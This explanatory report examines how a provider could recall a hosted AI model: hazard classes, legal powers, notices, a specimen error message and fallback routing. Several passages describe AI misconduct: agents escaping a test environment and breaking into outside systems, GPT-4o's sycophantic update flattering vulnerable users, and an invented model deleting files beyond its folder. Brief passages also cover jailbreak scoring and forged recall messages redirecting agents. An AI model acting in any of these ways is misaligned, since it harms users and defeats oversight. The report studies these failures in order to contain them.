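In the preparation stage, the company works out what could go wrong and sets thresholds for acting. In one of the paper's examples, clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen would trigger an emergency meeting. The company would then decide to keep the model only for an approved list of safety-critical users and return everyone else to the previous generation. The company also decides in advance who has the authority to act. The paper cites Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, and a similar practice at Amazon, where customer support agents can pull a product from sale. Contracts should tell customers that the provider may restrict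 the model, and safety-critical customers should have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, staff watch the model's inputs and outputs, repeat safety tests after each update and follow reports from users and the press. They work out whether each alert is a real incident, an approved exercise such as a security test, or a false alarm. They report real incidents to someone with the authority to restrict the model.

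The company then alerts the relevant authorities and other companies whose models may have the same fault, determines how severe the incident is, applies the restriction and moves customers to their fallbacks. Some restrictions have to be automatic, because if a manager had to approve a filter's action first, the dangerous text would already have reached the user. Staff still need the power to act manually when something is plainly wrong but no threshold has been met.

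In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the company repairs the model, restores service and looks for the cause.

The scheme dates from 2023, and companies have since put parts of it into practice. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which provided both an automatic limit on capabilities and a fallback. After the June suspension, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to give the government new safeguards to test independently. These are one company's promises, and they mostly concern corrections. They do not include a threshold at which Anthropic would withdraw a model on its own initiative, the part of the 2023 scheme that would most help customers plan.

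O'Brien and colleagues also point out that companies may hesitate to shut down a model because doing so loses them money, damages their reputation and may drive customers to a competitor that takes more risks. They expect this pressure to grow as more software comes to depend on each model, and suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to counter it.

### Why a jailbreak score is not a recall class

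The most developed proposal for grading AI hazards since then covers only jailbreaks. Anthropic published it on June 30, 2026, and is drafting a fuller version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
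- Ease of weaponisation is how little skilled effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. One that is already widely known online scores high.

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, so they correspond roughly to the FDA's factor of seriousness. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm, which is part of likelihood. The comparison with existing tools has no counterpart in the FDA's factors, because a contaminated tablet does the same harm whatever else the patient could buy. An attacker who loses one model, however, may switch to another, in which case withdrawing the first protects nobody. The technique that Amazon reported would score very low on this criterion.

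The criteria grade individual findings, whereas a recall class applies to a whole product. One model can have dozens of known jailbreaks with different scores, and the decision to withdraw it depends on the worst of them, how quickly the provider can block that one, and what other techniques people are likely to discover. A severe jailbreak that a new classifier can stop within an hour may not justify a withdrawal, but a series of moderate ones might if they show that the safeguards are failing faster than the provider can repair them.

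A jailbreak score also leaves out every hazard that does not involve an attacker, such as the GPT-4o update or an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake. Even for misuse, the score does not cover who would be hurt or how many customers depend on the model. It is best used as evidence of seriousness and likelihood in a broader evaluation.

### What the withdrawal itself would do

The FDA assesses the harm of losing a product separately from the hazard of using it. Its worksheet includes a market assessment, in which medical staff record whether removing the product would cause a major disruption to treatment and what alternatives exist. According to the form, this assessment "should not impact on the health hazard". The separation is imperfect, because the questions for the sixth hazard factor also cover alternative treatments. Keeping the two apart makes sense for models too, because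 if a provider lowers the class on the grounds that customers would suffer from a shutdown, those customers will believe the model is safer than it is.

The recalls of blood-pressure medicines in 2018 and 2019 provide unusually good evidence of what happens when a widely used product is suddenly in short supply. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared 13.8 million Americans who had been taking valsartan, losartan or irbesartan with 23.4 million people on similar drugs that had not gone into shortage. It used pharmacy records from a year before the first valsartan recall to about 18 months after it. The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more the first group changed than the second, so that trends affecting both groups cancel out.

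In the first 90 days, the share of patients switching drugs rose by 8.46 percentage points more in the recall group than in the comparison group, to more than three times its usual level. Adherence hardly changed. Patients in the recall group had medicine available on about 86% of days before the recall, and the estimated increase in the first quarter was about half a percentage point. Switching rose less among people who paid cash or had traditional Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so those with less support seem to have found it harder to move to another drug.

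The average of 8.46 points understates the disruption for those directly affected, because only 23% of the group had been taking valsartan, the only one of the three drugs that companies had recalled in that first quarter. Most of the others did not need to switch yet. *A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall* (Hedenmalm, Quinten and colleagues, 2023) found that valsartan users in Germany switched to a related drug about 30 times as often after the recalls as before. Valsartan's share of prescriptions for this type of drug fell from 35.9% just before the recalls to a low of 17.8%, and most of the lost share went to candesartan. The researchers saw no increase in patients stopping treatment.

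Less reassuringly, Kim and colleagues report that in a Canadian study, one in ten valsartan users did not fill a prescription for any drug of the same type, or of the main alternative type, within six months. Some of them would probably have stopped anyway. But the American study could easily have missed such people because it stopped counting a patient's days after their last supply ran out, so someone who never returned to the pharmacy did not lower the adherence figure. Together, the three studies suggest that most patients moved to another drug without a gap and that a minority may have stopped treatment unnoticed.

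The patients who managed well had close substitutes in stock, doctors who knew how to prescribe them, and FDA advice to keep taking the recalled drug until they had an alternative in hand. Customers of a hosted model may also have a close substitute available, and those who have tested it will know how to use it. But they can keep using the withdrawn model until they have a replacement only if the provider arranges it.

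A bridging period is a fixed time during which some customers can keep using the recalled model while they move to another. The provider might keep it running only for hospitals and emergency services, let existing tasks finish but refuse new ones, or allow only uses in which a person checks every output. The period should be long enough for customers to test the substitute, but it needs an end date, or some of them will never move.

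Bridging suits hazards that build up slowly. The cancer risk from affected valsartan was small even after four years of daily use, so one more month of tablets would have added very little. Stopping blood-pressure treatment for that month could well have been more dangerous for many patients.

The same reasoning rules out bridging when a single use can cause grave and permanent harm. A model that will explain how to make a biological weapon may do all of its damage in an hour, and keeping it available to approved customers is safe only if nobody else can get into their accounts. An agent that sometimes takes destructive actions should not keep its access to tools while its owner looks for another model, although it might safely keep drafting text for a person to read. The law can also forbid a bridge, as the June order did for foreign nationals. Bridging will therefore be ruled out for most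 Class I hazards, so customers whose work cannot stop need a fallback in place before the emergency begins.

### Who can make the decision

In most cases the provider decides. A drug company can likewise start a recall at any time, and the FDA's manual describes how the agency can press one that does not. The agency may first tell the company that the product breaks the law and recommend a recall, which still counts as the company's own decision. It may then formally request a recall, a step reserved for urgent situations and normally taken only when the agency has enough evidence to go to court. The request must specify the violation, the hazard class and the recall strategy, according to FindLaw's *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall*. A company that refuses may face a public warning, an injunction or the seizure of its goods.

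The FDA can issue binding orders only for certain products. The July 2021 edition of the manual lists food, medical devices, tobacco, controlled substances, biological products and human tissue, but not ordinary medicines. The tobacco order would suit hosted models quite well, because it lets an authority act on incomplete evidence but then requires it to show that evidence. The agency can make a company immediately stop distributing a dangerously defective product, but it must offer an informal hearing within ten days, and it can turn the order into a recall only after that. If the grounds prove inadequate, the order lapses.

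Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These models include the large language models behind most chatbots and agents. The Commission's *Article 93* page shows this wording unchanged in the version of July 27, 2026, after an amending law had altered other parts of the Act.

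A provider that does not comply with the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making the request. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter.

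Article 93 sets a less strict test for recall than officials imply when they call it a last resort. Before the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall omits this condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court might read the stricter test into that clause, but a provider should not count on it.

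In practice, the European Commission has moved gradually. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised recall over particular incidents.

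By October the AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment, and a power to take models off the market may be of little use against a model still in testing.

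It is also doubtful that the EU could judge a hazard quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and Christoph considers the AI Office badly short of staff for its duties. The office probably couldn't complete an evaluation within the FDA's timetable of two working days unless the provider had already done most of the work.

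The United States acted faster in June 2026 by using export controls, which were meant for another purpose. Greenberg Traurig describes the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. A provider with reliable identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans, so export controls are not a dependable way to withdraw a model from everyone. They would also be a poor fit for a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which endangered people in the United States as much as people abroad.

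Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a more permanent arrangement. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, their bill of September 24, 2026 would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For now, an American provider that receives an urgent request to withdraw a model has no equivalent of section 7.45 specifying what the government must put in writing.

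## Notifying users and everyone who builds on the model

Once a provider has decided what to withdraw, it has to tell its customers, many of whom have customers of their own. Section 7.49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Recall communications* (eCFR), describes how to do this for medicines. It still recommends telegrams and bold red type, but most of its advice suits hosted models with little change.

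### What belongs in a recall notice

The recalling firm is responsible for promptly notifying its direct accounts, the customers it supplied itself. The notice should be brief and identify the product by lot number or other codes so that recipients can find it at once. It should explain the hazard and the reason for the recall, and include exact instructions. It should also give recipients an easy way to report whether they have any of the product, such as a prepaid postcard. The firm sends follow-up messages to anyone who does not respond.

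For a hosted model, the equivalent of a lot number is the full list of names the model goes by, including aliases and the names used on cloud platforms. Such a list is easy to get wrong. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email about models that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026, with a correction that one model was not being deprecated after all. In a recall, leaving out a name would be worse than wrongly adding one, because customers who use the missing name would search their software for the listed names, find none, and wrongly conclude that they were unaffected.

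The notice should contain no promotional material "or any other statement that may detract from the message". Anthropic's June 12 statement did badly on this point because it also defended Fable 5's safeguards. The defense was reasonable, but the company could have published it in a separate post.

Recipients should follow the instructions immediately and, where necessary, notify their own customers in the same way. Make, a company whose software automates office tasks, notified its customers of a scheduled retirement. Its notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, names the two Claude models being retired, warns that existing automations using them will fail, and lists a replacement for each.

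### How far the notice should go

Under section 7.42 (reprinted by FindLaw), how far a recall extends, from wholesalers down to consumers, depends on the hazard and on how widely the firm has distributed the product. For a hosted model, cloud platforms and gateways correspond to wholesalers, application makers to retailers, and end users to consumers.

The depth of a medicine recall, meaning how far down the supply chain it reaches, determines who has to stop using or selling the product. A hosted model disappears for everyone at once, so depth only determines who gets an explanation. End users need one if they have something to do, such as checking code that the model wrote for them. If the model only wrote product descriptions for an online shop, telling the shop is probably enough.

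The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent situations when other ways of preventing use of a recalled product seem inadequate. A warning can go to the general news media or to a specialised audience, such as doctors. An AI provider would need to issue one if past outputs were dangerous and it could not identify the people who received them.

The regulation also calls for effectiveness checks, in which the firm verifies that consignees received the notice and acted on it. The firm contacts all consignees at Level A, more than 10% but not all at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D and none at Level E. FDA investigators obtain a complete distribution list for the recalled lots, according to FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), and the agency carries out its own audit checks. An AI provider already has a distribution list in its request logs, but the list covers only its direct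 accounts.

### Which channel reaches whom

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Status page | Engineers looking for the cause of a failure | Anyone who has not yet noticed a problem |
| Email to account owners | Direct customers whose address is current | Cloud platforms' customers; programmers who do not own the account |
| Response header | Software that calls the model before the cut-off | Programs that ignore the header |
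| API error text | Software that calls the model after the cut-off | Jobs that have not run yet; most end users |
| In-app message | People using the provider's own app | People using other companies' apps |
| Cloud platform's notice | The platform's subscribers | The users of whatever those subscribers built |

Email notices leave larger gaps than customers might expect. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells customers on cloud platforms, including platforms it operates, to look up retirement dates themselves. Microsoft emails the subscription owner, who may not maintain the software. The cloud company DigitalOcean sends emails 14 and 7 days before a planned retirement and puts a banner in its control panel.

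A provider can warn software that a model is being withdrawn by using a response header, a line of information sent with an API's reply. The web's standard "Sunset" header, for example, gives the date on which a service is expected to stop. Software receives this warning while the model is still running, so a header suits a recall with a bridging period better than an immediate shutdown.

Notices written for people will not help an agent that is running unattended. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) warns that scheduled jobs nobody watches are the most likely to fail unnoticed. An agent can also fail halfway through a task, such as after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one. Its software needs an immediate signal indicating whether to retry, switch models or stop and call a person.

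The standard error codes do not provide this information. Microsoft returns a 410 ("Gone") for a retired model. Google Cloud, like Anthropic, typically returns a 404, which a program may also get if someone mistypes the model's name. The web's code for material withheld for legal reasons, 451, would have suited the June suspension, but it does not include instructions for what an agent should do with unfinished work.

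Some providers publish planned shutdown dates in a form that software can read. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model list that programs can request. Microsoft offers similar data, and its health alerts can trigger a webhook, an automatic message to the customer's own software. Microsoft's labels need careful reading, because "Deprecated" in the data means that a model has already shut down, while in the documentation it means that the model still works for existing customers.

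### A specimen notice and error message

The notice below concerns an invented model, Larch 3, and follows section 7.49.

> **URGENT AI MODEL RECALL, CLASS II (notice R-17).** We stopped serving Larch 3 at 18:00 UTC on March 3 because, when it has access to files, it sometimes deletes files outside the folder it is working in. Customers have recovered most of these files from backups. Larch 3 will not return under this name. To check whether you use it, search your software for `larch-3-0901` and `larch-latest`. Pause any agent that used Larch 3, and check for files missing since February 20. Larch 2 does not have this fault. You can use it for text now, but test it before giving it access to files. If you supply Larch 3 to others, send them this notice today. Reply with STOPPED, STILL IN USE or NEVER USED by 18:00 UTC on March 4.

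Software that called the model would receive a matching error:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "type": "model_recalled",
    "notice": "R-17",
    "model": "larch-3-0901",
    "recall_class": "II",
    "reason": "unrequested_file_deletion",
    "withdrawn_at": "2027-03-03T18:00:00Z",
    "permanent": true,
    "retry": false,
    "running_tasks": "pause_and_alert_owner",
    "substitutes": [
      {"model": "larch-2-0301", "use": "text_only"}
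    ]
  }
}
```

The `retry` field stops a program from repeating a request that can never succeed. The `running_tasks` field is an instruction to halt the agent and alert someone, and `substitutes` limits the older model to work that does not involve files. Ordinary code should read these fields and act on them. If an agent's model read the error and decided what to do, an attacker might be able to redirect the agent with a forged recall.

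These fields would help only customers whose software could read them, so providers would have to publish the format well before an emergency and preferably agree on a common one.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud publish the following terms for planned retirements.

| Provider | Generally available models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | At least 3 months for specialised variants and image models; perhaps 2 weeks for previews |
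| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None stated |
| Microsoft | Normally an 18-month life, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | At least 30 days for previews |
| Google Cloud | No minimum stated; it announces the date once the next stable version is out | None stated |

Anthropic's 2024 policy promised at least six months' notice for most models. Anthropic gave slightly more than that for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, but recent models have had almost exactly the current minimum, with 61 days for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Opus 4.5.

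OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three months' for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Its policy appears to require six months for those two models too, because they do not resemble any of the specialised variants it lists as examples of models that get shorter notice.

Google's notice periods vary most. According to its changelog, Google gave developers 103 days' warning before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 15 days for three Veo video models. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google deprecated it and sent its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog has no earlier entry about this change, though Google may have emailed customers. In September, Google said it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Digital Matters lists December 1 as the date when requests for two of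 them would start going to newer models.

Customers can't rely on any of these notice periods in a recall. OpenAI and Microsoft both make exceptions for such cases, and Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice.

### DeepSeek's plan to replace V4 Pro

In September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its customers about a day's notice that it would replace a model, then dropped the plan. It told them on September 9 that it would release V4.1 Flash around the next day. V4.1 Flash would then answer every request for V4 Pro, at V4.1 Flash's lower price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. DeepSeek said its tests had found the new model better on all key measures, including performance and speed. The text of the notice survives in *DeepSeek launching v4.1 flash cheaper and more capable than v4 pro*, a discussion started by nickweb on the forum Hacker News.

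Several developers objected. One wrote that people who had tested a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing it on another model in live use, and asked DeepSeek to keep the old model for a fixed period. Another worked for an education department that puts its student chatbot through a safety review at each change of model, and said that every other upgrade had measurably changed how well the chatbot followed its instructions about sex, drugs and mental health. A third would have preferred a 404 error to a change that customers might not notice. Others replied that language models are unpredictable anyway, and that a cheap provider can't afford to run old models. These people chose to post, so their comments do not show what most customers thought. But the education department's problem is serious, because a model that does better on average can still do worse on the behaviour that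 matters most to a particular customer.

On September 10 DeepSeek postponed the rerouting of V4 Pro until 04:00 UTC on September 14, announcing the delay with the new model's release (DeepSeek, 2026). The next day it cancelled the rerouting, citing "user demand" in its *Change Log*, and said that V4 Pro would remain available at its existing price. DeepSeek did reroute two smaller models, V4 Flash and V4 Flash Vision Exp, on the day it released their successor.

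Customers who wanted to keep V4 Pro were choosing to pay much more. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) lists V4 Pro's off-peak output price as 13.5 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text), against 4 yuan for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek could reverse its decision to withdraw V4 Pro because the model was not dangerous. A provider may not have that option in a recall.

### GPT-4o and the people attached to it

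OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It restored access for paying subscribers after a backlash from users who liked the older model's tone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

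OpenAI (2026) gave subscribers 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal, which it announced on January 29, 2026, and which took effect on February 13. Developers who used GPT-4o's chat version through the API had about three months, as VentureBeat reported. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

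OpenAI justified the removal partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the group's importance. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

Some GPT-4o users felt they were losing a companion. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT-4o made me feel it". Fortune reports that users found GPT-5.2 a poor replacement, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged such relationships. The evidence consists of public posts and OpenAI's account of the feedback it received. It shows that the attachment was real for some users and strong enough to change OpenAI's plans in 2025, but not how many users were seriously distressed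 or for how long.

A notice written for developers is of little use to these users, because they have no code to change. They want to know whether they will keep their conversations and which model will answer next time. OpenAI explained on its help page that existing conversations would continue with newer models. In its January announcement, it acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people, but it also promoted the newer models' personalities and future features, which could easily have sounded like a sales pitch to someone who was upset.

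A recall may leave no time for a farewell, so the message has to appear when users next open the app. It could be as short as "We have withdrawn Larch 3 because of a safety fault. Your conversations are saved. Larch 2 will reply from now on, and it may sound different." If the company intends to keep the model's weights, as Anthropic has committed to do for all its publicly released models, it can add that it has not deleted the model, without implying that the model will return. If the company withdrew the model because the model flattered or isolated vulnerable people, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it should also tell users where to find human support.

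### Checking that the notice worked

Suppose 2,000 accounts used Larch 3 in the month before its recall. Twenty-four hours after the shutdown, the provider checks its logs for the previous 12 hours. The figures are invented.

| What the logs show | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to other models only | 1,700 | 85% |
| Requests that still name Larch 3 | 180 | 9% |
| No requests at all | 120 | 6% |

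Requests from the 180 accounts fail, so new Larch 3 output can't harm them. They probably have broken software or an agent stuck partway through a task, although some may only be running a monitoring script like Willison's. If the provider had kept the model running for a bridging period, these accounts would still be exposed to the hazard, and the provider would have to contact them more urgently.

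The provider should start with the accounts whose requests give the model access to tools, since these are the most likely to be running agents. If there are 20, staff can phone them all that day. The other 160 should get a second message, sent to a different contact where possible, naming the API key involved and the time of its last request. Customers can also investigate for themselves if the provider lets them export their usage by key and model, as Anthropic does.

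The 120 silent accounts may have stopped work because of the notice, or may only run a job once a week. The provider can compare each account's activity with its usual pattern and check again after its next expected run. It should also compare the logs with the replies to the notice. An account holder who replied STOPPED but whose account still sends requests has probably missed a copy of the software, and one who switched models without replying may not have looked for deleted files.

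Because the logs cover every direct account, a Level A check takes little more work than checking a sample. A Level C check of 200 random accounts would find only about 18 of the 180, and the provider could not identify the rest. A Level D check of 40 would have about a 2% chance of finding none (0.91^40).

Sampling is more useful further down the chain. A gateway appears in the provider's logs as a single account, even if thousands of developers use it, so the provider has to ask the gateway's operator for its own count. The provider can then phone a sample of the application makers and ask whether they have told their users.

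## Routing requests once the model is gone

Some software will keep sending requests for a withdrawn model, however clear the notice was. The provider, a gateway or the customer's own software can return an error, hold the request for later, or pass it to a substitute, with or without disclosing the switch. The customer is usually best placed to choose among these, because a provider can't tell whether the reply will be used in a spelling checker or a payment system.

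### Four answers, and when each is safe

Returning an error lets the customer see at once that something has changed, and it guarantees that no untested model acts in the old one's place. It also leaves someone without the result they were waiting for. This is a nuisance for someone using a research assistant, but it can be serious if an agent stops halfway through a change, so a person or an ordinary program should be ready to take over.

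Holding a request suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight reports. The longer a request waits, the more likely it is that the facts have changed. For example, an agent that reorders stock might run its held request after an employee has already placed the order by phone. Each held request therefore needs an expiry time, and the software should check the facts again before acting. Customers should not hold requests until the withdrawn model returns unless they know when that will be. Fable 5's customers did not know, and most waited nearly three weeks.

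Routing requests to a substitute model keeps the service running, and naming the substitute lets people judge its output. The service should identify the model in each reply, record it in the logs, and notify users if the change could matter to them. The service will only be as good as the substitute, so the customer should test the substitute before it is needed.

A provider should never hide a model substitution from the application maker. Silent substitution causes the least disruption at first, but if the output gets worse, the application maker will not know where to look for the cause, and its records will show the wrong model. DeepSeek's customers objected even to a rerouting that the company had announced. The application maker can reasonably skip notifying its own users about trivial tasks such as correcting spelling, since most people don't care which model does them.

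The right choice depends mainly on what the agent can do.

| Answer | Agent can only read | Agent makes reversible changes | Agent acts irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Acceptable, since the user can look elsewhere | Acceptable if a person can finish the task | Right if nobody is available to review the action |
| Hold | Useful when nobody is waiting | Useful, with an expiry time | Best if a person will review the action before it runs |
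| Named substitute | Usually best | Good if the customer has tested the substitute and logs every change | Only to prepare the action for a person to approve |
| Silent substitute | Tolerable for trivial tasks | Poor, because nobody knows which changes to check | Unacceptable |

Whether a change is reversible depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A customer service agent can correct a wrong delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

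Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a more formal reason for treating irreversible actions differently. They score a way of routing requests by its net value, *U* − *λC*, where *U* is the value of correctly completed work, *C* is the cost of computing, retries, human review and ordinary mistakes, and *λ* converts costs into the units of value. They leave severe harms out of *C* and instead cap the probability of each one, so a faster or cheaper service can't make up for a higher chance of, say, a serious medical error. In one example, a support assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. The paper proposes a framework and does not test it on a live system, but the distinction is sound and easy to apply.

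### Anthropic's fallback feature

Anthropic offers automatic substitution in one situation, when a safety classifier blocks a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer receives a normal reply with the field `stop_reason` set to `refusal`. A second field usually gives the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer has added a `fallbacks` parameter to the request, the API tries another model within the same call.

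The simplest setting is `"default"`, which lets Anthropic choose the fallback according to the category of the refusal. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands, as when a prompt asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic does not publish the API's default routing for each model, but its *Model configuration* lists Claude Code's fallbacks. When Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 refuses a request, Claude Code sends biology requests to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The default saves customers from maintaining a list of fallbacks, but it may send their work to a model they have never tested.

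Customers who want control can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. They can choose only from the permitted targets listed in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

| Model that refused | Permitted fallbacks |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None |

Customers should read the current list of permitted fallback models from the API, where it appears as `allowed_fallback_models`, because written copies go out of date. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5.

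Three parts of the reply show which model answered. The `model` field names the model that produced the message. A `fallback` block marks where one model took over from another and gives the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including those that ended in a refusal.

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but one flagged question can move the next hour of an agent's work to another model. These later replies have no `fallback` block, because no model refused anything on that turn, so software that looks only for the block will miss the change. Anthropic warns that the API may try the original model again at any time. An agent could therefore change models twice during one long task,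 and its owner would need to log the `model` field on every turn to see the changes.

The fallback feature does not work on batches of requests, and calls that a tool makes to a model need their own `fallbacks` setting. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. Anthropic provides a client-side library that retries refused requests on any platform.

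### What happens when the model is suspended

The fallback feature probably wouldn't help in a recall, despite its name. Anthropic states that "only a safety classifier decline triggers the fallback". If the requested model has hit a rate limit, is overloaded or has a server error, the API returns the error to the customer and does not try another model.

The documentation does not mention suspended models. In June, Anthropic returned a 404 for Fable 5 with the type `not_found_error`, so it was not a refusal. The `fallbacks` parameter already existed in a test version by then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Under the documented rule, a customer who had set it would still have received the 404, even if Opus 4.8 was working and listed first. This is an inference from the rule, since nobody seems to have published a test of the parameter on a suspended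 model.

It is unclear what happens if a model on the fallback list is suspended. Anthropic requires each request to be valid for every model it names, and rejects the request at the start if a fallback model lacks a feature the request uses. If the API treated a suspended fallback the same way, requests would fail even when the first model was available. Customers should keep the list in a settings file that they can change within minutes.

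Claude Code has a separate feature called fallback model chains. If the first model on the user's list is overloaded or unavailable, Claude Code switches to the next one, and it skips any listed model that Anthropic has retired. It presumably treats a suspended model the same way. The switch lasts for only one turn, so Claude Code would try the missing model again at each new message. It also does not check the list when it starts, so a user may not discover a misspelled model name until the fallback is needed.

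*Model failover* describes how OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, responds when a model is missing. OpenClaw switches models after a "model not found" 404 only if resending the request would not repeat an action. If the user picked a particular model for the session, OpenClaw reports the failure and does not substitute another. This is a sensible default for recalls, because the user may have chosen that model for a reason the software can't detect.

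A customer can test how its software handles a suspension before one happens. A retired model produces the same 404 code as a suspended one, so staff can put a retired model's name into a copy of the software and see how it responds.

### How fallbacks fail

A fallback is useless if whatever removed the first model also removes the second, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In June, Mythos 5 could not replace Fable 5 because the order covered both. Buying Fable 5 through AWS would not have helped either.

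Ordinary outages can also affect a model and its fallbacks at the same time. The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* describes an incident that affected Fable 5 and both of its permitted fallbacks, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that errors affected Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 for almost three hours on September 3, 2026. A fallback from another company protects against such failures and against an order aimed at one provider, but it needs more testing because the prompts and safeguards will differ more. It is reasonable to make a close relative of the original model the first fallback and another company's model the second.

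The substitute may have weaker safeguards than the original. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so Opus 4.8 may answer a request that Fable 5 refuses. Anthropic intends this because the weaker model can do less harm with the same request. A customer that chooses its own substitute in a hurry has no assurance that the new model's safeguards match its capabilities. If its application relied on the old model's filters to stop users from obtaining dangerous instructions, it may have lost that protection. A substitute can also refuse more than the original did. Opus 5 has biology classifiers with no fallback for the requests they block, so a research tool moved to it could stop answering some harmless questions.

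Rules that matter should therefore be in ordinary code, which stays the same when the model changes. Ahn and Kim (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Contracts* with an agent that writes investment briefings on 25 Korean companies. The checks they wrote in code passed on all 270 runs across three models. When they relied only on instructions in the prompt, some forbidden investment recommendations and internal data reached the reader. A safety filter added afterwards also prevented this, but it blocked so many acceptable answers that only 88 of 120 were useful, compared with all 120 with the built-in checks. The agent did not handle money, and the checks covered only faults the researchers had anticipated. Still, code can enforce a rule such as a refund limit whichever model is running.

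Retries can turn a small failure into a large one because they multiply across layers. If an application, its software library and its gateway each make up to four attempts at a failed request, one request could produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts, all of which will fail if the model is gone. Only one layer should retry, and it should stop immediately when the error shows that the model has been withdrawn. If two models are each set as the other's fallback, the software can also switch a request between them indefinitely unless it keeps a list of the models it has tried.

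A retry can also repeat an action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not rerun a response that was interrupted after Claude started a tool call, because doing so might carry out the same call twice. It keeps the finished part and continues from there. If the agent attaches a unique reference to each refund, the payment system also ignores a second request with the same reference.

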